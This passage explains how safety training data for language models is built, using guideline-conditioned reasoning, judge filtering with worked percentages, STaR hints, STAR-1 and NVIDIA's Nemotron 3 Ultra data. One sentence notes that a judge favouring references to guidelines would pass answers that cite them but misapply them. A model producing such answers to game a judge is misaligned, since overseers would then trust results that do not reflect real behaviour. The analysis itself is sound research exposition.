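Because the reasoning discusses the guidelines, the trained model learns to recall and apply them even when they are not supplied. The guidelines and the filter each improve the training data. Suppose a model behaves properly on 60 per cent of difficult requests, or 90 per cent when it is given the guidelines. Suppose also that a judge passes 95 per cent of proper answers and 20 per cent of improper ones. After filtering, 88 per cent of the answers written without the guidelines are proper, compared with 98 per cent of those written with them.

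The procedure resembles STaR's hints, which made checking the final answer nearly worthless. Guidelines carry less of this risk because they seldom dictate the exact reply. However, a judge that favours frequent references to the guidelines would still pass answers that cite them but misapply them.

*STAR-1* (2025) applies the same approach on a small scale. Its developers wrote guidelines for eight categories of risk, based partly on AI companies' published usage policies. They matched the guidelines to about 41,000 requests, had a model reason through each request, and reduced the results to about 1,000 training examples. NVIDIA's safety data for Nemotron 3 Ultra are far larger, with about 45,000 English examples written to follow a set response policy and roughly 90,000 translations. NVIDIA translated each translation back into English and removed those whose meaning had changed too much.

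Imitation alone did not teach every behaviour well. On a test of whether Nemotron 3 Ultra avoids inventing facts, the model scored 4.8 after fine-tuning, 46.3 after reinforcement learning and 78.7 after distillation. NVIDIA had rewarded one of its teacher models for declining to answer when unsure, and adjusted the reward during training to balance accuracy against invention. When to decline depends on what a particular model knows, so a model learns this poorly by copying answers from a better-informed one.
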